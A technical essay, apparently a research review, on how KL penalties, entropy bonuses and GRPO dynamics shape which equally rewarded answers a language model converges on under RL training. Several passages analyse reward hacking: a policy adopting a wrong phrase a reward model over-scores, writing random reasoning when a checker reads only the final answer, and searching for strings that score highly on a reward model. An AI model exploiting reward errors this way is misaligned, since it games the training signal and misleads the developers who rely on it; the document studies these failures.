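*Natural policy gradient* measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. In Lee and Ryu's formulation for a softmax policy, each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηQ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here η is the step size, and Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the current policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this rule with multiplicative weights, an older method for making repeated decisions. Answers with the same reward have the same factor, so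 A, B and C keep their ratio of 2 to 3 to 1 and end at about 33%, 50% and 17%.

In a one-step problem, k such updates multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(ηkr). This gives the best policy under a KL penalty, with the starting model as the reference and β = 1/(ηk). Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, and training longer is equivalent to weakening it.

For single tokens, the Q in this rule depends on how the current model continues, whereas the Q-value used so far assumes optimal choices later on. Two opening tokens may tie under the earlier definition because each can lead to a correct answer. But if the current model succeeds 90% of the time after one and 60% after the other, the update favours the first. Training can therefore make a kind of solution less likely just because the model isn't good at it yet.

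*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates failing to start a kind of solution from failing to finish it. It uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution to a Countdown puzzle and group them by their first number and operation. As the title indicates, the narrowing after RLVR happens at the start, where models stop trying some kinds of valid solution.

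### Drift from sampling

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, worked out what this does to natural policy gradient when there are two actions. If x is the probability of the first, the systematic push towards the better action is proportional to x(1 − x) times the difference in reward, which is zero at a tie. Random movement remains, and they compare it to genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene is in a small population. (A further term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, pushes x back towards an even split.)

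*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO. On average, its updates favour no correct answer over another, but the noise in each batch makes the policy drift until it gives only one or a few of them. *Rate or Fate?* adds that this noise is separate from errors in the reward and would exist even with a perfect checker. The noise also vanishes as one answer's probability approaches 1, so it can't easily restore an answer the policy has stopped giving.

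If the drift is neutral, each correct answer's expected share stays constant. So if every run ends with a single answer, the chance that a run ends with C equals C's starting share among the correct answers, which is one in six. Of 60 runs from the same starting model, about 30 would end with B, 20 with A and 10 with C.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found this kind of collapse in a small simulated problem with three correct tokens. Even when the three started equally likely, GRPO ended with one dominant token, while the total probability of a correct token stayed high. Once a token became so rare that a batch was unlikely to contain it, it received almost no training signal and did not recover. The paper attributes the collapse to both chance and a systematic bias towards likelier answers, like the one in the equation for plain gradient ascent. Whether that bias exists depends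 on the update rule, and a language model may not match either idealized version because it uses the same parameters for all texts.

Training can even settle on a worse action by chance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes a version of natural policy gradient that doesn't subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward before each update. If all rewards are positive, each update then makes the sampled action more likely. There is a nonzero probability that repeated sampling makes an inferior action so likely that the algorithm never samples any other.

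### When all the sampled answers tie

GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, so when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *ExTra* (2026) proves this and notes that any KL penalty is then the only thing changing the policy. With groups of eight, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, and a model that is right 99% of the time does so in 92%. As accuracy rises, the reward therefore moves the policy among tied answers less and less, while a KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference.

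*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) treats the missing signal as a defect and proposes giving every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. This helps most when all the answers are wrong, because it makes the model less likely to repeat them. But when all the answers are correct, the rule reinforces whichever ones the model happened to sample. These updates cancel only on average over many groups, so the drift among A, B and C would continue even at perfect accuracy.

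*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a practical drawback of the narrowing. Trained models often do better with one attempt per problem but worse when they get many attempts and need only one success. The paper argues that RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, but that most updates can no longer teach them any and only concentrate the policy further, which hides the gains.

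### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the equation above and conclude that maximizing average reward inevitably concentrates the policy on a few outcomes. They say the equation holds regardless of any entropy bonus or KL penalty, but that is true only of the part of the gradient that comes from the reward. A regularizer adds its own part, and the policy that maximizes the combined objective keeps tied answers in fixed proportions. Later in the paper, they more accurately describe regularizers as opposing and softening the collapse.

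Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the factor π(i) that gave the leader its advantage. The equation becomes

rate of change of log(π(i)/π(j)) = (r(i) − r(j)) − (π(i) − π(j)) × R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. For tied outcomes, the first term is zero and the second brings their probabilities back together. Training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so A, B and C get a third each. An error of 0.01 in C's favour raises its share only from 33.3% to 33.6%, which makes the map from reward to policy continuous here without any entropy bonus.

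Proportional shares can make the policy less accurate, though. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, and there are three correct answers and 1,000 different wrong ones. The wrong answers earn 0.05 each on average, or 50 in total, while the correct ones earn 3 in total, so the policy would be right only about 6% of the time. The practical algorithm limits this effect because it estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group and never divides by less than a fixed minimum.

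Sinha and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, using problems with several valid answers, all of which a program can list. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples, averaged over five seeds. Both methods included a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
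| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method needs tuning. On the causal task, its result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum probability.

In a simpler experiment, Sinha and colleagues used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but then went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. With inverse scaling, the policy kept reaching both about equally often, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

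The method therefore evens out only outcomes that someone has defined as different. In mathematics training, the natural outcome is the final answer, which A, B and C share. Inverse scaling would treat them as one outcome, so chance and the starting model would determine which of them training favours.

### What each regularizer favours

An entropy bonus gives tied texts equal probability, so a type of answer with more variants gets more total probability. In the grid experiment, a policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would reach the first destination 83% of the time, so the number of paths alone can't explain GRPO's near-total preference for that destination. If there are 100 equally rewarded ways to write A, 200 to write B and 1,000 to write C, the best policy with an entropy bonus gives C 77% of the time. An invented justification has fewer constraints to satisfy than a sound one,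 so it may well have more variants.

Wrong answers can be more likely in total than correct ones if there are enough of them. At a temperature of 0.1, a text that earns a reward of 0 is about 22,000 times less likely than one that earns 1. If wrong texts outnumber correct ones by more than 22,000 to 1, the model will usually be wrong.

Under a KL penalty, the number of variants doesn't matter by itself, because equally rewarded texts keep their relative proportions from the reference model. With reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for A, B, C and D, and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A about 33% of the time, B 50%, C 17% and D almost never. In the earlier example, the reference model gave B 0.1 and C 0.3, and C ended at 50%. The reward and penalty were the same in both cases, so the threefold difference in invented justifications came entirely from the reference model.

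Among equally rewarded behaviours, the entropy bonus favours those with many variants, and the KL penalty favours those the reference model already tended to write. Both do so regardless of whether the reasoning is sound.

### When the penalty is weak

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. But that probability can be extremely small. Under the best policy, the ratio of two answers' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp(δ/β), where δ is the difference in their rewards (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). The table shows how a reward error of 0.01 in C's favour changes C's share, which would be 16.7% without the error.

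| Penalty weight β | Factor applied to C's odds | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 18.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 35.2% |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 | 99.98% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10^43. The policy is still continuous in the reward, as Xu's theorem and its KL version require, but continuity offers protection against reward errors only if they are far below 0.001.

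If the rewards are exactly equal, the weight does not affect the proportions, and a correct answer that the reference model rarely writes stays rare compared with the other correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this is also true of the *forward* KL penalty, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. Some researchers had used this penalty in the hope of more varied answers.

If the rarer answer earns more, there is one weight at which the two are equally likely:

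β = (difference in reward)/(difference in log reference probability)

In one simulation, two good answers earned rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the switch between them at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy preferred the answer that was more probable under the reference policy at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10.

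They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty weights and seeds, all but one of the successful runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the reference model already preferred. The formula explains the preference for 1 but not the runs that ended on 2, since the best policy never reverses the reference model's preference between tied answers. Those runs fit the random drift described earlier.

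The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. It picks the good answer that the reference model is most likely to write, and calls it the anchor z. Every good answer y then receives

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The second term exactly offsets the reference model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model (1.60 with the forward penalty), compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA also did better on most measures of variety. In a drug design task, MARA usually found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but most of those differences were within the variation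 between seeds.

In the four-answer example, B is the anchor. At β = 0.1, the adjusted rewards are 1.04 for A, 1 for B and 1.11 for C. C, the invented justification, gets the largest bonus because the reference model produces it least often. Its share doubles from 17% to 33%. MARA suits tasks where all high-scoring answers are actually good.

MARA also prevents small reward errors from affecting the policy among answers above the threshold, because these answers all receive the anchor's reward before the adjustment. But the policy changes abruptly when an error moves an answer across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, β is 0.1, and an answer is a third as likely as the anchor under the reference model. If an error raises the answer's reward from just below 0.95 to just above, its odds against the anchor increase about fivefold, however small the error.

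### When the error is large

A bound such as ε/(2β) is useless once the reward error is much larger than β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how bad the result can be. It treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and examines how often the reference model's answers have extreme errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

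If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy almost always answers as the reference model does, but rarely gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. The table shows how much KL divergence it takes to raise the average reward by about 15 points by making such answers more common.

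| Reward above | Chance under the reference model | Raised to | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but the second policy's penalty is about 500 times smaller. Users would see almost no change, because all but one in 100,000 answers come from the same distribution as before. Measured reward rises by about 15 points, and average quality stays about the same. The formula for the best regularized policy also fails here, because the sum Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1 becomes infinite.

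Whether training would find these particular policies depends on its dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it would. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

It matters a great deal whether the error in the measured reward is independent of the answer's quality. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large for mediocre answers and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high measured reward then yields answers of only average quality, because mediocre answers with large positive errors are more common than excellent answers.

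To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, both for random strings of tokens and for text from a chat model. They then searched for strings that score highly on one of the reward models, Starling 7B-alpha. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. That gain would outweigh the KL penalty only at a β below about 0.0014, and ordinary high-scoring answers give far more reward for the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so worse cases remain possible.

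Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, and a 0/1 checker does this automatically. But a bound can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with a capped reward, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

A bad policy can maximize a reward even when that reward is bounded and accurate on average. Suppose one in 10,000 of the answers from the reference model above contains a certain phrase and is wrong. A reward model gives those answers 2 instead of 0 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the reference model's answers is 0.0002, which would look excellent in a test. Without regularization, the policy with the highest reward always uses the phrase. The table shows what happens with a KL penalty.

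| Penalty weight β | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.999% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% |

The phrase earns one point more than a correct answer and is 6,000 times rarer in the reference model, so the two are equally likely at β = 1/log 6,000, or about 0.115. A KL penalty can protect against a large error on a rare answer, but only if its weight is high enough for the error's size and rarity, which the developer usually doesn't know.

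### Choosing the winner on purpose

A tie-breaker reward, unlike either regularizer, adds a preference for one behaviour over another. With a KL penalty, its effect depends on its size relative to β. Suppose a checker can recognize invented justifications and subtracts a small amount for them. With the original reference model and β = 0.1, subtracting 0.01 lowers C's share only from 16.7% to 15.3%. Subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 6.9%, and subtracting about 0.3 lowers it to 1%. At β = 0.001, subtracting 0.01 removes C almost completely, but a reward error of 0.02 in C's favour would outweigh the penalty and make C the answer nearly every time.

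If no checker can recognize invented justifications, a developer can still change the reference model, for instance by first training it to imitate sound solutions. If this halved C's reference probability to 0.05 and raised the others in proportion, C's final share would fall from 16.7% to about 9%. The result is the same for any penalty weight, as long as A, B and C remain tied.

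## Does entropy regularization stabilize language-model training in practice?

The continuity theorem applies to a model that has reached the best possible balance of reward and entropy, with a fixed weight on entropy. Real training stops well before that point, uses very small weights, and usually computes the bonus or penalty one token at a time. Most researchers who add an entropy bonus want the model to keep producing varied answers during training, and they judge the bonus by its effect on accuracy. The bonus can keep answers varied and improve accuracy without making the model's behaviour any less sensitive to changes in the reward.

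### The weight in Xu's own runs

The three runs that Xu presents as evidence of instability all included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. This is consistent with the theorem. Xu's bound is infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, so the relevant bound is ε/(2β), which treats a whole answer as a single choice. With β = 0.001, this bound equals 500ε. It reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at a reward error of 0.002, and gives no constraint for larger errors. Two versions of a learned safety reward model could easily differ by more than 0.002 on some answer.

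The penalty was probably even weaker than its weight suggests. Xu's training divided each answer's reward by the standard deviation within its group, which magnifies rewards and their errors but not the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the penalty has at most half its nominal strength relative to the rewards. At a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 0.001 is effectively 0.0001, and the bound rules nothing out for reward errors above 0.0002.

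*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared training recipes over 910 runs by how many successful groups of answers each run needed. Runs that both added a KL penalty and divided by the standard deviation needed about as many as runs that did neither, as we would expect if the division offsets the penalty. The penalty had a weight of 1, which the paper describes as far above common values such as 0.04. Even a weight of 0.04 would be a great improvement on Xu's setting, since the bound would then be informative for errors up to 0.08.

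Stopping early may limit the policy's movement more than such a small penalty does. In the idealized natural policy gradient described earlier, k updates of size η without a penalty give the best policy for a KL weight of 1/(ηk). If ηk is 10, that weight is 0.1, and including a penalty of 0.001 throughout raises it only to about 0.1005. As training continues, the equivalent weight falls towards 0.001, so the policy is less protected. A real run doesn't follow this formula exactly, but its policy could respond smoothly to the reward just because it hasn't moved far from where it started.

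### What a per-token bonus leaves out

The usual entropy bonus, as given in *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), subtracts α times the entropy of the next-token probabilities from the ordinary loss at each token. The theorem's soft Q-values also include the entropy of all later choices, but this loss does not.

Suppose two opening words can both lead to a correct answer, but the first has one correct continuation and the second has 100. At a low temperature, the theorem's objective makes the second word 100 times as likely as the first. The per-token bonus makes the two words equally likely, because both lead to the same reward.

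If training with the per-token bonus converges, each token's probability is still proportional to exp(Q/α), but Q is now the average reward from choosing that token and then following the current policy. For text of limited length, exactly one policy meets this condition, and it varies continuously with the reward. We can calculate it backwards from the last token.

However, Xu's constant no longer applies. Its proof relies on log-sum-exp never changing by more than the largest change in its inputs, but the average reward under a softmax policy can. For example, if two tokens' values differ by 0.24 and α = 0.1, an error that raises the better value by 0.001 and lowers the other by 0.001 raises the average by 0.0012, because the policy also shifts towards the better token. If similar gaps occur at earlier tokens, the error can grow by a fifth each time, making it 38 times larger after 20 such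 tokens. The guarantee for complete answers, which held regardless of length, is therefore lost.

Developers often take the same shortcut with the KL penalty. *Advantage Matching* (2026) describes the full version, which sums the penalty over the whole answer and subtracts it from the total reward. Each token is then also penalized for the later departures from the reference model that it leads to.

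A KL penalty can also do little to keep the final answer from changing. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a model that earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own samples. Changing the reasoning would be penalized at hundreds of tokens, but changing only the final answer is penalized at just a few. The model can therefore increase its reward with the smallest penalty by converging on one popular answer, right or wrong, and leaving its reasoning mostly unchanged.

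### Why a plain bonus favours nonsense

Huang and colleagues put the vocabulary of a language model at about 150,000 tokens, which allows 150,000^1,000, or about e^11,900, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. In the theorem's objective at α = 0.001, a reward of 1 makes a text e^1,000 times as likely as a text with no reward. Correct texts therefore get most of the probability only if more than about one in e^1,000 possible texts is correct.

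If a correct text needs an acceptable token at every position, about 37% of the vocabulary, or 55,000 tokens, would have to be acceptable each time. Sensible prose allows far fewer, so the exact optimum would produce nonsense.

Suppose a checker reads only the last 10 tokens, which state the answer, and ignores the other 990. About one in e^119 texts is then correct. At α = 0.001, the best policy is right almost every time, but it writes 990 random tokens first because they earn the same reward as sound reasoning. At α = 0.01, a reward of 1 makes each correct text only e^100 times as likely as an incorrect one. That is too little to offset how rare correct texts are, so the best policy writes random tokens and almost always gets the answer wrong as well.

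Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a limit on the lost reward that also depends on the number of optimal responses. One of its terms is the entropy weight times the logarithm of the ratio of possible to optimal responses. This term is the earlier limit, β log(1/p), with a reference model that chooses uniformly among all possible responses. In Shen's small simulation with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

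The per-token bonus doesn't include the randomness of later tokens, so we can compare the tokens at each position separately. Suppose one token is sensible and each of the 150,000 others reduces the chance of success by v. Together, the others have 150,000 × exp(−v/α) times the sensible token's probability, so the model is more likely to pick one of them unless v is larger than about 11.9α.

| Entropy weight α | Loss in success rate needed to outweigh the bonus |
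|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 0.005 | 6 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 12 percentage points |

These figures assume that the loss gives the reward and the bonus equal weight at each token. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a bad first token can't lower the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, so at α = 0.01 the bonus outweighs the lost reward from the start. As the model writes more nonsense, its success rate falls, and later mistakes lower it by even less. A modest increase in randomness could therefore reinforce itself and grow out of control.

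### Collapse without a bonus, explosion with one

Without any bonus, entropy usually falls quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, call this *entropy collapse*. They trained eleven open models with the KL weight set to zero. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance, as a summary of the paper from June 2025 reports. The relation between performance R and entropy H closely followed

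R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this account, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy runs out.

The paper traces the fall in entropy to tokens that are already likely and also earn above-average reward. Training makes these tokens even more likely, which concentrates the distribution. Reinforcing a rare token spreads the distribution out. The first case is more common in most runs, so entropy keeps falling.

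The effect of an entropy bonus depends on how long the answers are. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems and the number puzzle Countdown, without a KL penalty. With short length limits (512 tokens for mathematics and 32 for Countdown), bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. When they allowed at least 4,096 tokens for mathematics, every weight they tried reduced accuracy. For Countdown, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512 tokens, where it fell from 64.12% to almost zero.

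Huang and colleagues explain this by the risk of an invalid token at each step. If the bonus adds a 0.1% chance of one at each step, a text of 32 tokens has a 97% chance of containing none, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance, and a text of 4,096 tokens has less than a 2% chance. This calculation exaggerates the damage because it treats every invalid token as fatal, when models can often recover from a mistake, but the results fit the pattern of greater harm in longer texts.

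In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy weight of 0.005, and entropy had exploded by step 40. The model gave nearly equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, even for the first token of an answer, and its text was mostly meaningless. A weight of 0.001 caused no explosion but did little to prevent entropy from collapsing.

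The range of useful weights is therefore narrow, and it changes between runs and within them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, describe the effect of a fixed weight as unstable across tasks and models. Shen found that a weight can also stop working partway through a run. In one GRPO run with a constant bonus, entropy was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after step 200, while performance stopped improving.

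Parts of the algorithm other than an entropy bonus also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used random rewards to isolate the effect of clipping, and found that limiting increases in a token's probability lowers entropy, while limiting decreases raises it. Developers can therefore keep entropy up by adjusting these limits, without adding entropy to the objective. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because clipping doesn't change which policy is best.

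### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

If the trouble comes from 150,000 mostly useless tokens, one remedy is to reward randomness only among the likely ones. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. TRE-K uses the two most likely tokens at each position, and TRE-P uses the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. The table compares TRE-P with a plain entropy bonus, both at a weight of 0.001.

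| Model and task | No bonus | Plain bonus | TRE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 57.04% | 56.64% | 58.28% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | 64.12% | 63.20% | 66.96% |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 73.52% | 73.66% | 74.27% |
| 7 billion parameters, Countdown | 72.38% | 72.60% | 75.30% |

The plain bonus changed results by less than a percentage point in either direction, and identical training runs often differ by as much. The gains from TRE-P on Countdown were larger. Widening the set by raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% brought the problem back, and the smaller model's accuracy on Countdown fell to 65.7%.

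But these methods lose the continuity guarantee. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with equal rewards. Huang and colleagues rescale the bonus so that it is the same for an even split over a small set as for one over a large set. Splitting the probability evenly between A and B is then as good as splitting it between A and C or among all three, so these policies tie again. If a tiny reward error favours C, the best policy gives C about half the probability and one other token the rest. A policy that was split between A and B then has to move about half its probability to C, however small the error.

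Shen's method, AEnt, computes entropy over a set of the most likely tokens, which make up a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, and does not rescale the result. An even split among more tokens therefore gets a larger bonus, so A, B and C would all keep some probability as long as they are in the set. The jump could return only at the edge of the set, where a small change in probability determines whether a token gets any bonus.

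Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, also limits the bonus to the positions in the answer with the highest entropy, often words such as "To" or "Then" that steer the reasoning. This avoids disturbing tokens that only complete a phrase. But once the policy strongly favors one of several equally good options, the entropy at that position is low. SIREN may then stop selecting that position, so the bonus no longer evens out the options' probabilities.

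Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, find the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov blocks their updates, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When entropy had levelled off under ordinary training, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Huang and colleagues describe the KL-Cov penalty as comparing the new policy with the one just before the update. This slows the policy's changes but doesn't keep it close to a fixed reference, so it can't provide the continuity that an ordinary KL penalty does.

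### Adjusting the weight during training

Other methods adjust the weight to keep entropy at a chosen level. *EntroPIC* (2025) does this with a feedback controller. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a method that raises the weight whenever entropy falls below a threshold. One threshold it tests is 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. SIREN replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between current and initial entropy.

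This anchoring mattered more than the choice of tokens in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. The first column of scores shows the accuracy of the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples, and the second shows the accuracy of a single answer.

| Method | Most common answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7% | 44.2% |
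| Plain bonus, weight 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN without the anchor | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Anchor only | 52.3% | 43.6% |

Without the anchor, entropy rose too high even at a weight of 0.0001. This may be because SIREN averages the bonus over only the selected positions, which strengthens its effect on each one.

Even with an entropy target, however, the policy can change discontinuously as rewards change, because the target fixes how random the policy is but not which answer is most likely. Suppose the target is the entropy of a policy that gives one answer 80% probability and two others 10% each. If A, B and C have equal rewards, any of them can get the 80%. Even a tiny reward error in C's favour makes it best to give C the 80%, so a policy that had favoured A moves 70 percentage points of probability from A to C.

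The cause is the entropy weight α, which is also the policy's temperature. A softmax policy gives C a probability of 80% when C's lead is about 2.1 times the temperature. As the lead shrinks toward zero, the controller has to reduce the temperature in proportion to keep entropy on target, so the theorem's constant, 1/(2α), grows without limit.

In practice, a controller sets one weight for the whole batch, so an error on a single prompt would hardly change the weight. An error becomes a problem when it favours the same style on most prompts, as systematic errors do. AEnt partly guards against this by keeping the weight between a lower and an upper limit. If the lower limit is above zero, the temperature can't fall to zero at a tie, though a very small limit gives a very weak guarantee.

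### KL penalties in late 2026

Developers still disagree about whether to include a KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) notes that some recent RLVR methods drop it to let the policy move further, while others keep it for better reasoning and more stable training. The paper keeps the penalty and calls it "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies". In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues find the same disagreement over entropy bonuses, with strong results both with and without them.

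Some developers use the KL penalty only early in training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to write database queries. The penalty's weight was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than with no penalty, and entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of 0.10. This schedule affects how the policy changes during training, but once the weight is zero, a small change in reward can again make the optimal policy jump when actions are tied.

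Other experiments compare fixed weights. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence, which tends to make their answers collapse, and found that a KL weight of 0.005 slowed the collapse only moderately. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training models whose performance had begun to decline, using each model's best checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference. Under weak penalties, the models still abandoned useful lines of reasoning, and a weight of 1 prevented them from learning.

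*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured behaviour more directly by testing whether the original model could take over a solution that the trained model had begun. This depends on the trained model still reasoning in a way the original can follow. With a KL penalty at the default weight of 0.001, handoffs went no better than without a penalty. At 0.1, the trained model wrote text much closer to what the original would write, but its accuracy fell by more than five percentage points.

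The next table compares these results with the bound for a whole answer. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

| KL weight β | Bound is empty for reward errors above | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | Handoffs no better than without a penalty |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | Collapse slows moderately |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Accuracy falls by more than five points |
| 1 | 2 | Learning stalls |

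The weights that would give a useful guarantee for errors of 0.1 thus hurt performance in these experiments. For an exact 0/1 checker, the theory predicts a much smaller drop in performance at β = 0.1 on prompts the reference model can sometimes solve. The larger observed drop may come from harder prompts, the per-token form of the penalty, or slower learning in a run of fixed length.

### Entropy does not measure sensitivity

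These studies report accuracy, entropy, variety and collapse. None trains a model under two slightly different rewards, with and without regularization, and compares the results. The random-reward experiments on clipping come closest, but they replace the whole reward and track only entropy.

Entropy is not a substitute for that comparison. In the four-answer example at α = 0.001, the policy has the highest possible entropy for three answers, yet an error of 0.01 in C's favour moves two thirds of the probability to C. If A instead leads every other answer by one point and α is 0.1, the policy almost always answers A. Its entropy is then close to zero, but the same error hardly changes the policy.

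Entropy is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the two models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in MATH-500. With Clip-Cov, which is meant to preserve entropy, the larger model solved 60.8% of these problems after 3,600 steps but only 0.2% after 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown to the maximum length, and the share that stated a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every answer in a group was then wrong, so the rewards gave the model little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus but also found that Clip-Cov slows collapses without preventing all of them.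 In some of its runs, low entropy accompanied useful learning.

A direct test would repeat the proposed experiment with two equally good ways of solving equations, varying both the KL weight β and the bonus. If the reference model uses both styles equally, a bonus of 0.001 for substitution should raise its share to 73.1% at β = 0.001 and to 100% at β = 0. If real runs at these two values of β gave similar shares, both far below the predictions, the smoothness would come from early stopping and should disappear with longer training.
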